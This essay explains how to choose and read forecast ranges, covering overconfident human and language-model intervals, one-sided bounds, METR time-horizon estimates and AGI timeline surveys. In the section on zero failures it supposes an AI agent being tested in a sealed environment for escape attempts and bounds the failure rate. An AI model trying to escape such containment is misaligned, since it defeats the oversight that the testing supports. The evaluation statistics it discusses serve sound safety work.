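An 80 percent range is therefore slightly harder to check for general overconfidence than a 90 percent one. For arrival dates, however, a checker can record a late miss sooner with an 80 percent range, because its upper end passes earlier. In the running example, the wait is 18 years for the 80 percent equal-tailed interval and 26 years for the 90 percent one.

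The calculation also assumes independent outcomes, and forecasts about AI are rarely independent. In October 2026, Todd reviewed five forecasts that he had made for an expert panel in August 2025 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Three were inside his ranges or on track to be, and he had badly underestimated progress in the other two. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he had forecast a best score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 percent by September. He partly blames his uncertainty about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, which affected several forecasts at once. Five such forecasts give less evidence about calibration than five unrelated ones, and the outcomes of even 70 forecasts of AI progress might depend on a few shared causes.

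### Ranges that people give from memory

Ranges that people estimate by judgement alone usually contain the true value far less often than their stated probability. In work that Alpert and Raiffa first reported in 1969, students gave 98 percent ranges for several uncertain quantities, and 42 percent of the true answers fell outside them. Their 50 percent ranges contained about a third of the answers.

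Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked three groups of about 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. The first group marked an interval on whichever scale felt comfortable, from a single year to a century or more, the second gave 95 percent ranges, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. Their ranges contained the truth 55, 43 and 45 percent of the time, respectively. The widths didn't differ significantly between groups, so asking for 95 percent ranges had little visible effect.

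*When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) supports this result with five experiments. The width of people's ranges hardly changed across a wide span of requested confidence levels. When people rated their own 90 percent ranges, their confidence could be 50 percent or less, and their hit rates were lower still. Overconfidence was therefore large for 90 percent ranges and smaller for 50 percent ones. A forecaster's intuitive range is probably close to a 50 percent range, whatever confidence level was requested.

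Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people for ranges they were "X% sure" contained the answer, to find out why such ranges contain it less often than people expect. Some of the shortfall came from random variation in width, because a range that is too narrow loses more coverage than one that is too wide by the same amount gains. Most of it came from ranges that were consistently too narrow for what people knew, sometimes only 40 percent as wide as necessary. For a bell-shaped forecast, a 90 percent range that narrow covers 49 percent of outcomes.

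Knowing the subject doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and university students to give ranges for quantities relating to the IT industry and the students' university, so that each group was expert in one subject. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the true values, which raised the hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much.

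How the question is asked matters more. Teigen and Jørgensen got wider ranges by asking people for improbably high and low values, or by asking a separate question for each end. In another experiment, 80 percent ranges contained the right answer 39 percent of the time when people gave both ends together and 57 percent of the time when they gave each end separately. *How To Survey Confidence* summarizes research on a four-step method that did better still. Experts gave a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and only then their confidence in the range. Their 80 percent intervals contained the right answer 68 percent of the time, still 12 points short.

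These results are also relevant to model-based forecasts, because many of their inputs are ranges set by judgment. Lifland's 80 percent range for the doubling time of AI time horizons was 2.5 to 9 months. If a range like that had only 50 percent coverage, the corresponding 80 percent range would be about 1.4 to 16 months. Nothing suggests that this range was too narrow, but any such error in an input carries through to the simulation's output, however many draws it uses.

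### Widening a range to the stated level

Forecasters could widen intuitive ranges that are too narrow, but Gelman points out in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) that those who know about overconfidence may already have done so and can't tell whether to do it again. He suggests starting with the unadjusted guess, assuming it covers a third of outcomes, and multiplying its width by 1.5 to get a 50 percent range. Multiplying that width by 3 gives a 95 percent range. For positive quantities, the multiplication applies on the logarithmic scale. He tried this on the career passing yards of the American football player Tom Brady, widening 20,000–100,000 to 13,000–150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was inside the original range.

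Gelman's factors assume a bell curve. A reader of his post suggested that people's errors are closer to a Cauchy distribution, a curve with very heavy tails. The assumption makes little difference at 50 percent and a lot at higher levels. Starting from a range that covers a third of outcomes, the factors are:

| Target coverage | Bell curve | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 5.3 |
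| 90% | 3.8 | 10.9 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 22.0 |

The data from Yaniv and Foster look more like the right-hand column. For each person in the 95 percent group, they calculated how much wider the ranges would have to be to contain 95 percent of the answers. The median factor was 17, and the lowest was 5. For ranges that start at 43 percent coverage, the factor would be only 3.5 with a bell curve but 16 with a Cauchy curve. The measured factors are rough, because with 42 questions each depends on a person's third-largest miss. Even so, they suggest that people can correct intuitive ranges with some confidence up to 50 percent coverage, but with very little at 95 percent.

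In the group that used comfortable scales, ranges three times as wide would have contained about 80 percent of the answers, and ranges about nine times as wide would have contained 95 percent.

### What readers accept

Very wide ranges are also less useful to readers. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) found that people traded accuracy against informativeness when ranking estimates. In one case, people saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and learned that the answer was 159. Ninety percent preferred the narrow range, although only the wide one contained the answer.

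The narrow range, which people preferred, also has the better (lower) interval score at 80 percent coverage, with 100 against 250 for the wide range, and at 90 percent, with 190 against 250. At 95 percent its score rises to 370, and the wide range ranks better. People in this example therefore treated a near miss roughly as the interval score does at 80 or 90 percent coverage.

Participants in the flood experiment by Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, by contrast, rated a 90 percent range that contained the outcome well above a 50 percent range that missed it. The two results are compatible, since the flood ranges were 7 and 3 km wide and the wider UN range was almost useless. Readers seem to forgive a miss when the alternative is uninformative. Neither experiment tested the step from 80 to 90 percent, which is much smaller than the difference between the two UN ranges.

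The coverage level can also change the shape of the distribution that readers imagine. In Rinne and Mazzocco's rainfall study, readers imagined a flat distribution more often as coverage rose. This mistake is also worse for a wider range, because more of the range lies in the thin tail.

### Ranges from language models

Language models also produce ranges that are too narrow. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the annual shortfall in silver supply. The models could search older news articles and had to give 90 percent ranges. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1 percent coverage, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, reached 61.5 percent. When three of the models gave ranges at 80, 90 and 95 percent, they widened their ranges as the level rose, but coverage fell further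 short of the target. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so coverage may have improved since.

GPT-5.4's ranges covered 75 percent of outcomes when the prompt asked for a 90 percent range and 68 percent when it gave no level. An unlabeled range from a chatbot is probably closer to a two-thirds range than to a 90 percent one.

Small models from 2024 and 2025 hardly responded to the requested confidence level. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked for ranges on order-of-magnitude questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63 percent of the time at a stated 90 percent confidence, 59 percent at 95 and 64 percent at 99. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the models reason as if they could access only part of their own distribution, without its tails. In *Bayesian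 Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models estimated population statistics, such as how common an illness is, and their 95 percent ranges contained the truth only 9 to 44 percent of the time. Both tests concern existing facts, so they are less direct evidence about forecasts than *QuantSightBench*.

Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with *conformal prediction*, which uses questions with known answers. The researcher records how far each answer fell outside its range (a negative number if it fell inside), sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and widens every new range by the distance at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ out of $n$. This brought coverage close to the stated level at every level tested. The method needs at least 4 known answers at 80 percent, 9 at 90 percent, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. At these minimums, the correction depends only on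 the largest distance. The method also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for a technology without precedent.

### What institutions publish

Institutions use very different levels. The last column of this table shows each convention applied to the running example, with equal tails unless the convention uses another type of interval.

| Publisher | Level | Running example (years) |
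|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site (quartiles) | 50% | 2.5 to 9.8 |
| European Central Bank, historically | 57.5% | 2.3 to 11.1 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" | at least 66% | 1.9 to 13.0 |
| US Congressional Budget Office | two-thirds | 1.9 to 13.2 |
| Federal Reserve staff, Reserve Bank of Australia | 70% | 1.8 to 14.1 |
| Bank of England, shortest range | 90% | 0.2 to 18.1 |
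| United Nations population projections | 80% and 95% | 1.4 to 18.0 and 0.7 to 35.5 |

Several of the coverage levels used in economic forecasting come from a rule about width. If past errors follow a bell curve, one standard deviation on either side of the forecast covers 68 percent, which the Federal Reserve's policy committee describes as approximately 70. The European Central Bank's range was twice as wide as the average absolute error. For a bell curve, that error is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations, so the range covers $2\Phi(0.80) - 1$, or 57.5 percent. These percentages don't apply when the forecast is skewed. In the running example, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation covers 91 percent rather than 68.

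Mitchell and Weale give a better reason for stopping at levels such as 70 percent. They interpret a central bank's range as describing the middle of the distribution. Economists know more about ordinary years than about financial crises, and such a range commits them to a claim about how often outliers happen, but not about how bad they could be.

The IPCC assigns probabilities to words so that "likely" means the same thing throughout its reports. But a "likely" range can have any coverage from 66 to 100 percent, so a reader can't recover a distribution from it. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Methodology* (2024) encourages users to look at the prediction intervals as well as the medium scenario because projections to 2100 are very uncertain.

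Gelman also prefers 50 percent intervals because they are more stable to compute and because he thinks it is better to show roughly where values will fall than "to attempt an unrealistic near-certainty". Carpenter liked the last reason but expected people to read 50 percent intervals as 95 percent ones out of habit. The evolutionary anthropologist Richard McElreath uses 89 percent in his textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, partly to show that all such numbers are arbitrary.

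*What size predictive intervals should we use* argues for 80 percent intervals over 95 percent ones. Under a bell curve, the 95 percent interval is 53 percent wider, which the post considers too much extra width for 15 more points of coverage, and models tend to be less reliable in the tails. The argument is stronger for skewed forecasts, since the 95 percent interval in the running example is more than twice as wide as the 80 percent one.

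An 80 percent range seems the better default when giving a single range around an arrival date. Its ends depend less on the assumed tail than those of a 90 percent range, and it misses few enough outcomes that readers won't go badly wrong if they treat it as the plausible range. A 90 percent range makes sense for forecasters with hundreds of past outcomes to check it against, such as those who predict hospital admissions every week.

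Forecasters with room for two ranges can follow the United Nations and publish both 80 and 95 percent ranges, so that readers can see how heavy the tail is. In a lognormal forecast, the ends of the 95 percent equal-tailed range are 1.53 times as far from the median as the ends of the 80 percent range, measured on the logarithmic scale. For the forecast with heavier tails, the ratio is 1.94.

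## One-sided bounds

A one-sided bound is enough for readers who need only one end of a range. An organisation preparing for a milestone wants to know how soon it might arrive, and a hospital wants to know how many patients might come at most. In the running example, a one-sided bound is "at least 1.4 years, with 90 percent probability".

Each end of the 80 percent equal-tailed interval, 1.4 to 18.0 years, is a 90 percent one-sided bound. In general, the ends of an equal-tailed interval with coverage $1-\alpha$ are one-sided bounds with probability $1-\alpha/2$. A planner who wants to be 95 percent sure that the milestone will have arrived needs the upper end of the 90 percent interval, 25.9 years. Using the 95 percent interval by mistake would give 35.5 years, which is a 97.5 percent bound and almost ten years later.

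The ends of a highest-density interval have no fixed probability of this kind. This table gives the one-sided probability of each end for several 80 percent highest-density intervals, all from forecasts with a median of 5 years:

| Forecast | Interval (years) | Lower end as a bound | Upper end as a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, standard deviation of the logarithm 0.25 | 3.4 to 6.5 | 94% | 86% |
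| Running example | 0.3 to 11.7 | 99.8% | 80.2% |
| Running example, densest on the speed scale | 2.1 to 86.4 | 80.2% | 99.8% |
| Same chance of arrival in every instant | 0 to 11.6 | 100% | 80% |

A reader who sees only "80 percent: up to 11.7 years" cannot tell which row applies. The probability of a later arrival is somewhere between 0 and 20 percent, and the reader would need the whole forecast distribution to find it.

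One-sided bounds are also easy to score. Brehmer and Gneiting give the consistent penalties for a single percentile. For a report $x$ of the percentile with probability $p$ below it and an outcome $y$, the simplest one is

$$S_p(x,y) = \left(\mathbf{1}(y \le x) - p\right)(x-y).$$

With $p = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.1 for each year the milestone arrives before the bound and 0.9 for each year it arrives after. For an upper bound of 18.0 years, the penalty is 1.3 if the milestone arrives at 5 years and 6.3 if it arrives at 25 years. The interval score at 80 percent coverage is ten times the sum of the penalties for the 10th and 90th percentiles.

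### Deadlines and ceilings

Suppose an organisation must choose a date by which its preparations will be finished. Each year that finished preparations stand idle costs 1 unit, and each year of being unprepared after the milestone costs 9 units. If the organisation moves the date $b$ later by a day, it saves a day's idle cost when the milestone arrives after $b$ and pays nine times as much when it arrives before $b$. The two effects balance when

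$$1 \times P(\text{arrival after } b) = 9 \times P(\text{arrival before } b),$$

so the probability of an arrival before $b$ must be 10 percent. In the running example, the best date is 1.4 years from now, the 90 percent lower bound. The expected cost is then 7.3 units. It would be 15.2 units if the organisation planned for the median, and 8.0 if it used the lower end of the 80 percent highest-density interval.

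The upper tail does not affect the best date. If the slowest half of the outcomes took twice as long, the expected idle cost would rise, but the organisation should still be ready after 1.4 years. It does not have to estimate how heavy the tail is, which is hard.

A ceiling on harm depends on the upper end of the range. If the 80 percent equal-tailed range for next week's hospital admissions is 4,000 to 9,000, a hospital system with beds for 9,000 patients has a one in ten chance of running short. The lower end, 4,000, doesn't help managers decide how many beds to provide. If they can accept only a one in twenty chance of running short, they need the 95th percentile, which lies above the 80 percent range.

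### Zero failures in n trials

Tests for rare harms often find none. Suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent 300 times in a sealed test environment and it never tries to escape. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could still be positive, so the useful result is an upper bound on the true rate.

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time:

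$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation $3/n$ relies on $\ln(1-p)$ being close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 300 trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 1 percent, and the exact bound is 0.99 percent. For 10 trials, it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent. An evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of "at most one failure in 1,000" with 95 percent confidence. For a 99 percent bound, the 3 becomes 4.6.

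This is a confidence bound, so no more than about 5 percent of such test series would give a bound below the true rate. A probability for the rate itself requires a starting distribution. If the evaluator starts by treating all rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, the distribution after 300 clean trials peaks at zero and falls from there. Its 95 percent highest-density interval runs from 0 to 0.99 percent, which almost exactly matches the rule. The equal-tailed interval runs from 0.008 to 1.2 percent. The highest-density interval is the better summary here because the equal-tailed interval leaves out zero, as it did in the boundary case that Liu and colleagues described.

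Repeated trials of the same task may not be independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a case in which they clearly were not. METR runs each model six times on each task. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the 300 clean trials were 50 tasks with six runs each, and the task completely determined the result, there would effectively be only 50 trials, and the upper bound would be 5.8 percent instead of 1 percent.

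### Forecasts with probability on "never"

An upper bound may not exist if the milestone might never arrive. Let $\pi$ be the probability that it arrives at all, and let $G(t)$ be the probability that it arrives by time $t$ given that it does. The overall probability of arrival by $t$ is then $\pi\,G(t)$. To find the overall percentile at level $u$, one has to solve

$$\pi\,G(t) = u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G(t) = \frac{u}{\pi}.$$

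If $u$ is greater than $\pi$, no date solves the equation. If the running example gives "never" a 20 percent probability and keeps the lognormal for the rest, the 10th percentile rises only from 1.4 to 1.6 years, while the median rises from 5 to 6.9 years. The 90th percentile no longer exists, and the mean becomes infinite.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May from AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The panelists gave the probability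 that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expect this agreement if it happens.

The median expert gave a probability of 80 percent. The conditional forecast had a median of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
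|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the conditional 62.5th percentile, because $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. This is about halfway between the conditional median and the upper quartile, or around 2057. The overall 90th percentile would be the conditional 112.5th, which is impossible, so an 80 percent equal-tailed interval has no upper endpoint before 2100. The widest equal-tailed interval that ends by then has 60 percent coverage and runs from 2039 to 2099.

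The institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast and leaves out the condition. A reader could easily take this to mean a 50 percent chance by 2050, but combining the two answers gives about 40 percent.

The calculation is only an illustration, because it combines the medians of two separate questions. Suppose three panelists gave probabilities of 60, 80 and 95 percent for AGI before 2100, and conditional probabilities of 50, 20 and 90 percent for arrival by 2050. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, and multiplying them gives an overall probability of 40 percent by 2050. But the panelists' own overall probabilities are 30, 16 and 86 percent, with a median of 30. To get the right figure, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

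The remaining 20 percent also mixes several outcomes. AGI could arrive in 2130, or never, or it could exist before 2100 without most of the panel agreeing that it does. Someone who is sure AGI will come eventually has a 90th percentile after 2100, while someone who gives 20 percent to "never" has no 90th percentile, yet both could give the same answers to this survey. A forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing a lower bound and the probability of arrival by one or two fixed dates, neither of which depends on what happens after 2100.

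### "At least 16 hours"

An "at least" claim can also come from the limits of a measurement, as in METR's estimates of time horizons. METR fits a curve relating an AI system's probability of success on a software task to the time the task takes a human expert. The 50 and 80 percent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

The 80 percent in an "80 percent horizon" is a success rate, not the coverage of an interval, and the horizon can have its own 95 percent interval. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A forecast of such a horizon can include other, unrelated percentages. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives a 50 percent chance that some model will have an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours or more by 2030.

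METR's intervals come from *bootstrapping*, which means drawing random samples from its own data and repeating the calculation on each. In January 2026, METR (2026) explained that the lower end for Claude Opus 4.5, 1 hour 49 minutes, is the value below which 2.5 percent of the repeated calculations fall. The ends are therefore 97.5 percent one-sided bounds, at least as far as the choice of tasks is concerned. Here are several of METR's intervals for the 50 percent horizon, including two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differ in how METR scored the model's runs:

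| Model | Estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Estimate divided by lower end | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older task suite) | 4.8 | 1.8 to 20.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5 to 66 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one scoring | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, other scoring | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 5.5 | 161 |

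The upper ends are always further from the estimate than the lower ends, even as ratios. Lee (2026) explains why in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. To measure a model, METR needs tasks the model can solve and harder ones it can't, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it hard to put an upper bound on its ability. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

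Adding more long tasks helps tighten the intervals. In late January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models became significantly tighter, especially at the upper end. By May, though, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were still unreliable with the larger suite.

The "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview reflects this ceiling. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the 95 percent interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, so the 97.5 percent lower bound is 8.5 hours, not 16. METR did not attach a probability to the 16. If the repeated calculations followed a lognormal distribution with the same 95 percent interval, about a quarter of them would fall below 16 hours, which would make "at least 16 hours" roughly a 74 percent bound rather than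 a nearly certain one.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing the scoring moved the lower end of the interval by a factor of 2.6 and the upper end by a factor of 285. The higher upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The data support a lower bound of 5 hours under either scoring but put almost no limit on the upper end, so a one-sided bound would be the better summary.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the time horizon of a newer OpenAI model when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The suite of short-answer tasks had no long ones, and the fitted curve gave 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail all of them, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The assumption seems reasonable for tasks that long, but it reduced the estimate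 by a factor of eight without any new data.

METR has since raised its ceiling with an updated evaluation, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would take a little over seven months to reach the ceiling of a suite whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon.

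In the new evaluation, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. With zero successes, the rule for zero failures gives an upper bound on the success rate. If there had been 30 designs, for example, the 95 percent upper bound would be about 10 percent.

A bootstrap interval for a time horizon leaves out some kinds of uncertainty. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its model had lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent systems by up to 20 percent, and that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as its task suite saturated. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore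 much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Converting an equal-tailed interval to a scale of AI difficulty preserves its endpoints but not the distance between them.

Performance on real work can differ from performance on the test tasks by much more than the interval allows. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compared benchmark results with data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI. It estimated that AI completes tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and METR says that professionals who already know the project would probably be faster. The bound "at least 8.5 hours" applies to performance in METR's suite, not to office work.

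### Choosing one side or two after seeing the data

An evaluator might publish a two-sided interval when a result is clearly within the measurable range and a one-sided bound when it is close to the edge. Choosing based on the result in this way lowers the true coverage. Feldman and Cousins (1998), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, called the practice "flip-flopping" and calculated its effect.

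Their example is a physicist who measures a quantity that cannot be negative, such as a mass. The measurement $x$ has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. If $x$ is below 3, the physicist publishes a 90 percent upper limit, $x + 1.28$. If it is above 3, the physicist publishes a 90 percent equal-tailed interval, $x \pm 1.64$. When the true value is 2, there are two ways to miss it:

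- The upper limit is too low if $x$ is below 0.72, which happens 10 percent of the time.
- The interval starts too high if $x$ is above 3.64, which happens 5 percent of the time.

The published ranges contain the true value only 85 percent of the time when that value is between about 1.4 and 4.3. Either method alone would have missed 10 percent of the time, but the physicist's policy combines all of the upper limit's misses with half of the interval's. Under the same policy, ranges labeled 95 percent would contain the true value only 92.5 percent of the time.

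Feldman and Cousins remove the choice between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval. For each possible true value, they rank each possible measurement by its probability under that value divided by its probability under the allowed value that fits it best. They accept measurements from the top of the ranking until their total probability reaches 90 percent. The published range contains every possible true value for which the actual measurement was accepted.

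For example, a detector might expect 3 background events and 0.5 events from a real signal. The probability of seeing no events is then 0.03. The best-fitting signal would be zero, which gives a probability of 0.05, so the ratio is 0.6. The method accepts any count from 0 to 6. Ranking by probability alone would favour the shortest set of counts, as in an older method by Crow and Gardner that Feldman and Cousins describe. At a 90 percent level, the probability that the older method excludes varies from 1.8 to 8.9 percent on the low side and from 1.1 to 7.8 percent on the high side, so its limits, like the ends of a highest-density interval, have no fixed meaning.

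With the new ranking, small measurements automatically produce a range that starts at zero, and larger ones produce a range with a positive lower end. In the bell-curve example, the switch occurs at 1.28. However, for a measurement of 0, the method's upper limit is 1.64, which is looser than the standard 90 percent limit of 1.28. *Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals* (2007) therefore objects that the method does not offer a choice between an interval and a standard upper limit, because its limit is a different quantity.

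*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), a set of lecture notes, mentions two other complaints. The first is that physicists can no longer choose whether to publish a limit or a range, though according to the notes, removing that choice is the whole point. The second is harder to dismiss. If two experiments observe the same small number of events, the one with the higher expected background gets a tighter upper limit, so the noisier detector seems to provide more information.

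METR reported "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview along with the same kind of 95 percent interval it gave for other models, which avoided flip-flopping between one-sided bounds and two-sided intervals.

Forecast distributions are less vulnerable. In the running example, "within 18.0 years" and "between 1.0 and 25.9 years" both have a probability of 90 percent. A forecaster can look at the distribution before choosing which one to publish without affecting the coverage under the forecast, because the outcome is still unknown. Choosing after the outcome is known can hide a miss. If a forecaster publishes 1.4 to 18.0 years and the milestone arrives after 25, the range has missed, but the forecaster can still quote "at least 1.4 years, with 90 percent probability" as a success. An outcome can't fall outside both ends at once, so a forecaster who picks the side afterwards can always claim to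 be right. Anyone who checks calibration should therefore use the bounds as originally stated.

### How "at least" and "more than" steer readers

The wording of a one-sided bound also affects readers. Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, ran three experiments with climate-related forecasts. Some gave a lower bound on a probability, such as "over 70 percent chance" of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific. Others gave an upper bound, such as "under 90 percent". Both could describe the same forecast of 80 percent, but "over" made people think about the event happening, while "under" made them think about it not happening.

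The wording of a one-sided bound can influence how accurate a forecast seems. Suppose one forecaster gives El Niño a 60 percent chance and another gives it "at least a 50 percent chance". The second forecast is less precise, but if El Niño occurs, some listeners may consider it better because "at least" implies a positive expectation and perhaps a rising trend. Teigen calls such implications surplus meanings and notes that they can arise whether or not the forecaster intends them.

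The experiments concerned bounds on probabilities, and bounds on dates may work differently. If the effect carries over, "at least 1.4 years, with 90 percent probability" would draw attention to a long wait, and "at most 18.0 years, with 90 percent probability" to the milestone's arrival, although both come from the same forecast. The first phrase could hinder a reader who needs a deadline and so has to consider the 10 percent chance of an earlier arrival. "There is a 10 percent chance that it arrives within 1.4 years" gives the same percentile but emphasizes the early arrival.

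## Ranges for AI arrival dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, publishes his whole forecast distribution, so a reader can calculate several kinds of range from it. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, calls this milestone top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI.

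The distribution is right-skewed, with a mode of 2028 and a median of 2030. Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2028. His 80 percent equal-tailed interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, or from about 1 to 25 years after Ord's essay. Ord also splits the probability by US presidential term:

| Period | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
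| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | 100% |

The most likely year, 2028, falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one. The current term had less than three years left in March 2026, and most of its probability lies near the end. Which period is "most likely" therefore depends on the length of the periods the forecaster compares.

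### Where the highest-density interval ends

Ord does not give a highest-density interval. By his figures, only 76 percent of the probability lies before January 2037, so any 80 percent interval must end after that date.

The highest-density interval must also end before the equal-tailed interval does. The 14 percentage points of probability between January 2037 and the 90th percentile are spread over about 14 years, an average of 1 point per year, and because the tail is falling, the density at the 90th percentile is lower than that. At the 10th percentile, in 2027, the density is at least 5 points per year, because 10 points fit into less than two years and the curve is still rising. Dropping a little probability from the top of the equal-tailed interval and adding the same amount at the bottom therefore makes it shorter, as in the running example.

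If the highest-density interval leaves 1 percent below it, it has to reach the 81st percentile, 5 points beyond January 2037. The density averaged 3.25 percent per year in the term before that date and is lower afterwards, so those 5 points take at least a year and a half. Because the density falls throughout the tail, the first 5 of the 14 points between January 2037 and the 90th percentile take at most 5/14 of the time, or about five years. The interval would therefore end between 2038 and 2042, roughly a decade before the equal-tailed one.

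A journalist could write four accurate headlines from this distribution:

| Summary | Headline | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | "Expert-level AI most likely in 2028" | A 73 percent chance that it takes longer |
| Median | "Even odds of expert-level AI by 2030" | A 10 percent chance that it arrives after 2050 |
| 80% equal-tailed interval | "Expert-level AI between 2027 and the 2050s" | A 63 percent chance that it arrives before 2033 |
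| 80% highest-density interval | "Expert-level AI by about 2040" | A chance of nearly one in five that it arrives later |

### Ord's case for the 80 percent range

Ord wants forecasters to lead with the 80 percent interval, which he considers a decent way to express the range of times a person finds credible. He objects to single numbers because almost everyone would hear "4 years" as roughly "between 3 and 5 years". Kokotajlo actually gives a 10 percent chance that AI arrives within a year and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 25 years.

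Ord also thinks that most people treat a named year as the date after which they may complain that nothing has happened. If the event hasn't occurred by then, they may dismiss the forecaster and perhaps the forecaster's whole community. Kokotajlo's distribution shows how unfair this could be. It gives TED-AI a 28 percent chance of arriving before January 2029. If it has not arrived by then, the remaining 72 percent becomes the whole forecast, and its midpoint lies at $28 + 36 = 64$ percent on the original scale. The median would move from 2030 to early 2033 even though the forecaster had not changed his mind about anything else.

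Single numbers can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. People who are worried or excited about AI often talk about the next few years, because an early arrival would matter so much. More conservative commentators say AI is more likely to arrive in 10 to 20 years than in just a few. Ord points out that both statements can be true at once, as they are for his own distribution.

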